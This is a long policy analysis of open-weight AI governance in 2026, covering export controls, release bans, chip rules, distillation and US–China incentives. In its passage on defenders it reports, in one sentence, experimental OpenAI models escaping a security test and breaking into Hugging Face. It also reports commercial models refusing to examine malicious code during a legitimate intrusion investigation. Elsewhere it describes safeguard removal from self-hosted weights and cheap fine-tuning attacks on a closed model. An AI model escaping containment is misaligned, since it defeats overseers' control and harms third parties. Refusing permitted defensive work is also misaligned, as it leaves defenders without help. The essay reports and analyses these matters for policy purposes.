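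EU and Chinese requirements could conflict over documents. The AI Office in Brussels can demand technical documentation and, if that isn't enough, access to the model to evaluate it. The company has published its weights but probably not the details of its training methods. If those methods include a restricted technology, sending them to Brussels could count as an export from China, and the exemption for public technology wouldn't cover it. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Because this company's weights are already public, only the training processes remain a problem. To share any restricted methods, the company would have to apply for a Chinese licence, and if Beijing refused, it could not obey both governments.

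A Commission order to withdraw the model would not conflict with Chinese or American law, because no rule in either country would stop the company from deleting the official files. But the American and Chinese governments would have no duty to help the Commission find the remaining copies.

If a company in San Francisco had built the same model, it would have the same duties in Europe. It would not need an American export licence to publish the model, and a Chinese firm that used the weights for a public chatbot would have to satisfy the Chinese authorities. The American company would also avoid the Chinese form of the document conflict, though the letter to Anthropic shows that the US government can suddenly restrict unpublished technology too.

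The one legal way for either company to avoid most of the European work is to exclude Europe. Meta did this in 2025. Its Llama 4 licence denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use on the European market, a business that builds the model into a product there anyway takes on the developer's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

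## Whether open release defeats rules that differ between countries

Meta could deny Europeans a licence for Llama 4, but it could not keep the published weights out of Europe. Supporters of common rules conclude from this that a national limit on open release does little until every country with a capable developer adopts it, while opponents of such limits conclude that no country should adopt one. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models.

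### The permissive-country argument

Both sides rely on the weak-link argument for a central agency, applied to model weights:

1. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Copies of the weights cross borders freely.
4. Therefore the most permissive country with a capable developer sets the level of protection for every country.

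Nobody seriously disputes that publication is permanent. The claim about safeguards is also well supported, for example by *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. CAISI, its American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts.

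Some open models have few safeguards to remove. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together just before its weights came out, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Better methods could weaken this premise. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that American researchers are well placed to develop ways to remove dangerous abilities before release and safeguards that users can't easily remove. If a model had never learned to attack software, a user would have to teach it, which is much more work than getting it to stop refusing. But it would be hard to remove a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming, because the two depend on much of the same knowledge.

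Copies of open models cross borders freely. Hall cites Mozilla's count that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. The machines needed to run the largest models are harder to move and much harder to hide. Anyone without their own data centre has to use someone else's, and its operator can monitor them.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. A country's protection against AI-assisted hacking also depends on how quickly its companies fix their software, how well its police pursue criminals, and who can rent large numbers of chips. The permissive country determines only when people with suitable hardware can start using an ability without the developer's supervision. If that country has no advanced developer, its release rules don't affect other countries, however loose they are.

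The closest thing to a real test came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive, and promoted it as a model any company could run in any country. Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls this release the market's reply. The day after Z.ai's release, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

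One day is far too short to train a model, so the timing was at least partly luck. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the restricted models, performing about as well in the British tests as American models from the previous November to February. The order kept the strongest models from foreigners for a while, and also from Americans, whom it was not meant to restrict. But it couldn't stop foreigners from using a model with somewhat older capabilities without any supervision.

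### How much time a ban buys

A national ban on open release therefore mostly buys time. A simple formula shows how much:

T = min (c + h), taken over all developers

Here c is the month a developer reaches a capability, h is the number of months it waits before publishing the model's weights, and T is the month the capability becomes openly available. If a developer never publishes the weights, h is infinite.

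Suppose company A reaches the capability at month 0 and never publishes. B publishes at month 5 and C at month 9, each under a different government. It doesn't matter whether B reached the capability at month 5 and published immediately or reached it at month 3 and waited. The table adds a fourth company, D, that would publish at month 14.

| Who is under a ban | First open release | Time gained |
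|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 5, by B | – |
| A | Month 5, by B | None |
| B | Month 9, by C | 4 months |
| C | Month 5, by B | None |
| B and C | Month 14, by D | 9 months |

Without D, a ban on both B and C would be effective until some new developer caught up, which might take years. The two bans are worth more together than separately, because C's government gains nothing by acting alone but adds five months if B's government has already acted. This is a better argument for common rules than the claim that national rules are useless, because it shows that the first country's ban has some value and that the second country's ban increases that value.

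Governments could also require a waiting period. If B had to wait three months, the first release would come at month 8. If B had to wait six months, C would publish first, at month 9, so the last two months of B's wait would not delay the first release any further.

Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing K3's weights, which gives a real value for part of h. The British and American institutes tested the model during that time and published their results four days before the weights came out. Their tests were selective, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and no law required Moonshot to wait for them. The White House now has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That seems backwards, since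 a government can still act on a closed model after release.

Each company's dates depend on what the others do, but the formula treats them as fixed and independent. If C learns from the models that B publishes, a ban on B also slows C, so the delay is longer than four months. If the ban sends B's customers to C, the extra money may help C finish sooner. B may also depend on A, for example by distilling A's model through its API, so A's decisions about access can change B's date even if A never publishes anything.

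The dates are also uncertain. Only one developer has to be quicker than expected for T to come early, so T tends to fall before the earliest of the best guesses. Each new developer therefore shortens the likely delay a little, even one that most people expect to finish last.

The formula also omits how many people can afford to run the model, what harm they would do, and how others use the extra time. Four months could be very valuable if software companies use A's closed model to find and fix flaws in their software, but worth little if they wait.

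### How far open models trail closed ones

The July analysis by Britain's AISI gives the most detailed public estimate of this delay. AISI first gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. For each open model, the researchers found the closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases.

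GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse. From these results, AISI estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

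The network test is weaker evidence because AISI used only a few simulations, with no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. A bigger limitation is that both open models matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

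Kimi K3 had not done so in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average in the same simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. They also gave it 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest closed models did so with an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

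K3 looked much closer to the frontier in general rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models. A general ranking is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous capability becomes openly available, because a model can nearly match the frontier for most customers while remaining well behind it for attackers.

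Other organisations measure the gap differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own estimates, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the American government's estimate.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
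| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

The four-month gap in general ability equals 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The British figures suggest that the gap in cyber ability has narrowed, but Epoch's later cyber estimate is near the top of the British range, and its estimates of the general gap have hardly changed. The safest conclusion is that open models have been trailing closed ones by three to eight months.

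The table shows gaps between public releases. A closed developer often has a model for some time before selling it, so the time from when the first company reaches an ability to when anyone can download it is longer than the table suggests. The gaps are also of little use for estimating how long a ban on one open developer would delay access, because that depends on how far behind the next open developer is, which none of the sources in the table measured. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are only weeks apart, banning one of them would delay access by weeks, whereas a Chinese rule would cover all three.

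### Control after publication

Running a model requires chips, so a government that can't control the model's weights may still control access to the hardware. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, which might be chip makers, the data centres that rent out chips, and the websites and cloud services that distribute models.

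Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company covered by the rule. The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

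The rule counts computing as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

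The same rule formally deletes the unenforced 2025 control on the weights of closed models. The department gave up its general control on weights while extending its control over the machines.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. If it works, Chinese developers will reach each new capability later, which raises c in the formula. It will do much less about models that are already public. Running a copy of K3 takes far fewer chips than the limit allows, so even a Chinese company could rent enough. The rule wouldn't apply at all to a criminal group with a front company in Europe.

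Some chips also get past US controls. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms abroad while American policy on them was unclear. That figure comes from one unnamed person, but by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

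Even so, chips are easier to control than weights. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, but a buyer refused by the main chip supplier has to find another with comparable chips. So a country that controls scarce hardware can be strict on its own, at least until someone else can make that hardware. Just Security is probably right that such controls can delay rivals but can't determine who leads in AI.

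Working through hosts and distributors could be a better way to limit misuse of existing models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes many export controls, argues that policymakers should recognise that the firms providing access to models are often well placed to do this. A cloud company that hosts K3 can check its customers, filter their requests and close their accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Most K3 users depend on a host because few people own enough hardware to run it.

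According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering a much cruder version in September 2026, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order would affect a hospital that uses a Chinese model to sort its records as well as a criminal who uses one to hack the hospital. Rules on customer checks and monitoring would fit the danger better and could cover American open models too.

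Users could still choose a host in a country without such rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres with graphics chips in 30 countries. Far fewer countries have frontier developers, so common rules for hosts would need more governments to agree than common rules for release. Rules for hosts would also have less effect as models shrink, because users can run small models without a host. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

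### Leaks from closed models

Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that its abilities stay with the developer. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. But Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think distillation could account for the performance of Moonshot's K3, and notes that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers distillation's influence overstated. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies with the most to gain from blaming distillation.

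The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse at attacking software than in general rankings. This is plausible because hosted American models refuse much of this work, so a company that trained on their answers would get few examples of it. If distillation is the explanation, the safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to open ones. But K3's developers may instead have given cyberattacks less attention.

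Training data can also spread abilities. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms are selling data to Chinese laboratories, which use it to improve their models, and that existing US law could stop the sales.

Theft would be more serious than any of this, since a thief could publish the whole model. Customers could also weaken a closed model's safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, cheaply and with few examples.

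Gomes correctly concludes that a ban on publishing weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. But the risks are not equal, because OpenAI can still monitor and withdraw a model that a customer has altered through its service. Leaks are a good reason to protect closed models better, and because of them a ban on publication would gain less time than the simple formula implies. Leaks would make the ban pointless only if they were as quick and complete as publication, and the measured gaps suggest that they are not.

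### Added risk and the benefit to defenders

Another objection to a ban is that only the marginal risk of a release should count. Similarly, dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that a government should block a release only with extraordinary evidence that rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Under its proposal, most rules would apply to whoever controls each decision.

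This standard is reasonable for most models, but it has to compare a new model with what people can already use unsupervised. K3 completed the British institute's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and four closed models had completed it earlier. If those count as existing tools, K3 added almost nothing. But their developers could monitor users and ban them, while anyone with enough chips can run K3 privately. According to the institutes, K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks once someone directs it and gives it a way in. This makes K3 a real addition to the tools available to attackers who would otherwise risk being noticed.

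In the example of companies B and C, B's publication at month 5 makes the new ability available to everyone, and C's publication four months later may add little. A government that judged each release by its added risk would therefore be strict with B and lenient with C. B might reasonably complain that C was going to publish anyway, but B would still be responsible for making the ability available four months earlier.

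Open models help defenders too. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its staff wanted to use American commercial models to analyse the intrusion, but those models refused to examine some of the malicious code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. This helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

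Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

An October study by Epoch AI supports Papadatos on speed. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers could respond by shortening the delay, but many organisations take much longer to install updates than a browser does.

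Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need models that will handle malicious code, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights. Google's vetted programme for security teams shows that a developer can give defenders a less restricted model and still keep control of it. But a company that can't send its data elsewhere would need its own copy, and smaller organisations may never pass the vetting. For them, an open model several months behind may be more useful than a better one they can't get. The best time to publish the weights would be after defenders have had the closed version long enough to fix the vulnerabilities it can find, and the present gap of four to seven months gives them some of that time.

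### Whether restriction hides use

Gomes argues most directly that restriction can backfire. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some to use unauthorised tools, some to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to move to providers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of how people use AI, and the risk might not fall.

Some evidence for this displacement comes from the chip trade, where export controls led to smuggling. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Both examples show people getting around restrictions, but neither concerns a ban on publishing model weights. The survey covers staff using public AI services at work, and the providers of those services can still see what the staff do on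 them.

Whether a ban on open release would hide more AI use depends on what people switch to. Somebody can monitor them for the first time if they move from a downloaded model to an API, but monitoring stays as poor as it was if they download a foreign model. The argument that restrictions hide use is strongest against restrictions on closed models, such as those in June 2026. A foreign customer who lost access to Fable 5 and switched to a private copy of GLM-5.2 went from a company that kept logs to no supervision.

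Gomes proposes allowing open weights but putting the controls in the hardware. Chips could produce a verifiable record of the work they do, a process called attestation, and limit very large jobs that lack one. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes accepts that older chips without these features would remain in use for years and that the records could threaten civil liberties. Attestation would also be a poor way to catch an attacker who runs a small model on an ordinary computer. A country that makes its own chips could leave the controls out, so chip-making countries would have to agree on the hardware controls even if they never agreed on which models to publish.

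## Whether rivalry makes models more open or more closed

Governments that see each other as competitors find it harder to agree on controls for chips or models. Some analysts expect this rivalry to make models more open, because a company or country that trails the leader can win users, influence and a say in technical standards by giving its model away. Others expect it to make models more closed, because governments come to treat powerful models as strategic assets and want to keep them from their rivals.

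NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, contains both arguments. If American models were open, foreign governments might not bother to build their own, and Washington would have more influence over global norms. But hostile governments could use the same models militarily, and would need fewer of the chips that the United States was trying to deny them. NTIA did not decide which effect was larger, because nobody knew how much open models added to those governments' military research.

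The effect of rivalry on openness probably depends on who is publishing. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, interviewed a senior engineer at Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. The engineer thought that publishing China's largest models changed little for its national security. Few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale. The United States has that hardware, but it already has stronger models. By contrast, an American company that published the world's best model would give its rivals something they did not have.

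### A release game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how these incentives interact. Two states, A and B, have equally powerful models, and each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to publish its own. If only one publishes, it gains g in users and influence, and the other loses l because the world builds on its rival's model. Each state also suffers harm d, for example from cyberattacks, whether one model is published or both. The table gives A's results when l = 2 and d = 4. B's are the mirror image.

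| A's choice | B's choice | A's result | If g = 3 | If g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish | Hold back | g − d | −1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Publish | −l − d | −6 | −6 |
| Publish | Publish | −d | −4 | −4 |

When g is 3, A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by publishing. If B publishes, A gets −4 by publishing and −6 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual release are both stable, but both states prefer mutual restraint. An agreement needs no penalties, but each state has to believe the other will keep it. A should hold back only if the probability that B will do the same is greater than l / (l + d − g), which is two-thirds here. If l, the cost of being left behind, rises from 2 to 4, A has to be more than 80% sure.

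When g is 5, publishing is A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both states publish and get −4, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is sure its rival will keep its promise still gains by breaking its own. An agreement would need a penalty for publishing. A penalty above 1 makes mutual restraint stable, and one above 2 makes holding back the better choice even if the other state publishes. Evidence that convinced both governments that d was 6 could have the same effect as a penalty, because it would return them to the first case.

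A state that puts d near zero expects to gain by publishing alone and to lose nothing if everyone publishes, so it would expect a treaty limiting releases only to reduce its influence. One such state is enough to cause a release, and a more worried rival then also does better by publishing. Negotiators may therefore have to agree on how dangerous a release is before they discuss inspections.

The situation in late 2026 matches neither stable outcome, since Chinese companies publish strong models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. The game leaves out the sales a leader gives up by publishing. If those sales are worth more than l, the leader keeps its model closed even when its rival publishes. The game also treats each country as one player, but a company loses the sales while its government worries about the lost influence, so the two can want different things.

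### Why Chinese developers publish

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of China's open models in late 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China and, a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese developers had to catch up with less hardware. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power. The Brookings count of large AI supercomputers implies about 20%, but China is far behind on either figure.

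A company short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives this as one reason to release a model's weights, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines. Moonshot's experience fits this explanation. Three days after launching Kimi K3, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to a headline from Yicai, the outlet that published *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026).

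Publishing also brings attention and trust. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang cite Zhipu's Li Zixuan, who said the company concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that it could become famous by publishing and still earn money from its API. Li added that Zhipu could enter the American market only with open models, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's API.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. Domestic chipmakers can tune their products to a published model, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Ministries and banks can run it offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut them off. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects other countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Cheung and Wang compare the approach to the development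 bank that China founded a decade ago, except that this time the recipients already have the benefit.

Because these motives support one another, differences between companies are better evidence than a list of motives for whether the state or the companies are in charge. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API, and Chinese media described a dispute between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted API revenue. If Beijing had ordered companies to publish, neither firm could easily have withheld these models. Companies with less to lose from giving models away seem to have acted first, and the government then built a foreign policy around their releases.

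Still, Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, so it must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Local governments also subsidize the industry. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to reward developers, with the city of Beijing offering vouchers for computing power. The 
term "state strategy" fits this permission and these subsidies, but it is a poor description of each company's decision to publish its weights.

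### How Washington changed its mind

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the military, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. According to Just Security, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by promoting the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from publishing weights. After DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the export of AI models to China and their import from it. Another Just Security article notes that the ban would have covered open models. Neither approach became the administration's policy, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights.

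Rivalry with China was the reason for both positions, but the world's use of open models shifted toward Chinese ones. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so publishing them seemed mostly to help others catch up. Two years later, Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The article argues that banning American open releases would not slow China but would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. It concedes that downloads don't necessarily lead to products or revenue.

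In the game's terms, American officials began to worry less about d and more about l. But the government can't make publishing profitable just by recommending it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that people everywhere will adopt the best open models, wherever they come from, but still has to discuss how the companies that make them would earn money. It also dismisses the security case on the grounds that critics offer "little to no supporting evidence", which is too quick given the results of the British and American tests of K3.

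Some Washington analysts still see Chinese open models mainly as a threat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all. It also complains that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. The test results are a reason to worry about any open model with weak safeguards, but the complaint about displacement supports limits only on Chinese models.

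### The industry letter

American companies joined the argument on 24 July with Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories at first and more than 250 by August. The signatories argue that open models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI, create competition, and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of the weights they release, but oppose a ban because defenders need capable models too. They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers better access to computing power.

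The signatories go further and suggest that openness may be one of the best routes to safety, as it was for software. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, points out that this comparison is weak because outsiders can look for flaws in software by reading its source code, but can only test an open model. Testing is still useful, and outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but it gives much less assurance than reading source code.

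Many signatories had money at stake. 吕 explains that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and that in March it announced it would spend $26 billion on open models over five years. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents out machines for open models, so it does well either way. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that can't afford to train a large model. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the letter's arguments, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

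吕 attributes the initial absence of OpenAI and Anthropic to commerce too. Both were preparing to go public at valuations near $1 trillion, which depended on expensive closed models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. This weakens the commercial explanation, since OpenAI's finances can hardly have changed in two days. Signing committed the companies to little, since it did not oblige them to publish anything.

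Constantin also argues that Anthropic had made the letter's case for itself in June, when the government restricted its models. The two cases overlap only partly, because a company can object to an order that shuts down its service and still think that publishing the weights would be dangerous.

The signatories wrote about American leadership but did not mention China. Their letter defends distillation as a common technique, says that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, and takes no position on what Moonshot did. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* therefore overstates the letter when it interprets it as rejecting the charge that Moonshot built Kimi from stolen material.

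### Distillation and lost access

Three days before the letter, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models. According to Huxiu, Bessent proposed an investigation that could lead to sanctions, a place on the Entity List, and a rule that American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Fudan University lists other responses to distillation: a policy memorandum from the White House science office, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Moonshot denied the accusation. Its head of enterprise business said K3's progress came from the company's own design work.

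The Fudan page attributes the American response to unease about China's progress, especially with open models. That is probably part of it, but the American companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to stop customers from using their products to build cheaper rivals, and they would have it even if Moonshot were not Chinese.

Measures against distillation are likely to affect openness mainly by restricting access to closed models, because a developer that fears copying has a reason to check its API customers more strictly and turn some away. The measures don't forbid anyone to publish a model. Lawfare doubts that sanctions would work, since they make it harder for Chinese companies to obtain American technology without removing the rewards for building competing models. Sanctions would also come too late for models that are already public.

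Americans have closed access for other reasons too. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected American organisations, amid warnings that it could find and exploit software flaws and might help someone develop a biological weapon (Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). The company made that decision because of the danger. The government imposed the export restrictions in June, and rivalry shaped them, since they applied to foreigners. The Commerce Department lifted them after 18 days, on 30 June (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

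Even a short interruption can change which models foreign customers choose. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use Chinese models they can download rather than depend on a technology that officials in Washington can switch off. In the game, this raises g for whoever publishes next. The two claims about rivalry can therefore both be true and reinforce each other, because each time one country closes its models, the other gains more by opening its own.

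### Why Beijing drafted controls after Xi praised openness

On 17 July, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries must encourage open source. On 16 October, his government proposed export controls that would cover the publication of China's most powerful models. CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights.

The dates make a sudden reversal unlikely. On 7 July, ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had held talks with developers about limiting foreign access, and CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, according to Cheung and Wang. Webster adds that the speech itself was balanced. Openness was the first of Xi's four points, and security and control was the second. The phrase about open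 source dates from a 2017 government plan. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to combine them.

Observers have since offered several explanations for the draft. One is fear of misuse, which the ministry itself cited. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. Before the draft appeared, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might make "the same calculation as the US" as its models approached Mythos's abilities. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, likewise describes the July discussions as mirroring the American controls of June.

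Another explanation is that China now has technology worth protecting. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, writes that the country learned from the rest of the world for four decades and must now decide how much to share. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say much the same. A third explanation is that Beijing wants leverage. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of models, though it is not doing so now. State media describe the draft more mildly, as marking boundaries rather than restricting for its own sake (Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026)).

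The draft's terms help to choose between these explanations. A government worried mainly about misuse or about losing technology would examine open releases most closely, because everyone gets a copy and nobody can supervise the users. The draft's automatic licence instead makes open release easier than most private deployments abroad. Fear of misuse does explain the draft's specific entries on malicious code and software flaws, but leverage better explains its general treatment of large models, because officials could tighten the procedure later. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public in the same week as the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

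The draft also resembles earlier proposals by Chinese legal scholars. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic open-source technology should only have to file with the authorities, that frontier technology should face export controls and a security assessment, and that technology vital to national security should generally stay closed. Cheung and Wang predicted in August that Beijing would adopt such a system. Their prediction was broadly right, though an automatic licence is much less strict than the assessment Chen proposed.

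Webster rejects one further motive for Beijing to stop the release of an open model, the fear that dissidents could use it against the Communist Party. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance, and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more likely reason.

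### Regulatory arbitrage and a world split by openness

Rivalry between governments also gives companies more options for responding to regulation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model this as a three-step game. A government regulates what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still supplying customers in the first (regulatory arbitrage). Finally, the government either tolerates the arbitrage or extends its law to conduct abroad.

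Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where courts accepted its fair use defence, and Europeans could then use the service without Google having copied anything in Europe. An AI developer can similarly train a model in a country with looser rules for use in a stricter one. Open weights make this even easier, because users can download the model and run it in their own country. A developer that sells nothing in the stricter country also has little to fear from being shut out of its market, though most large developers sell API access and so remain exposed to that risk.

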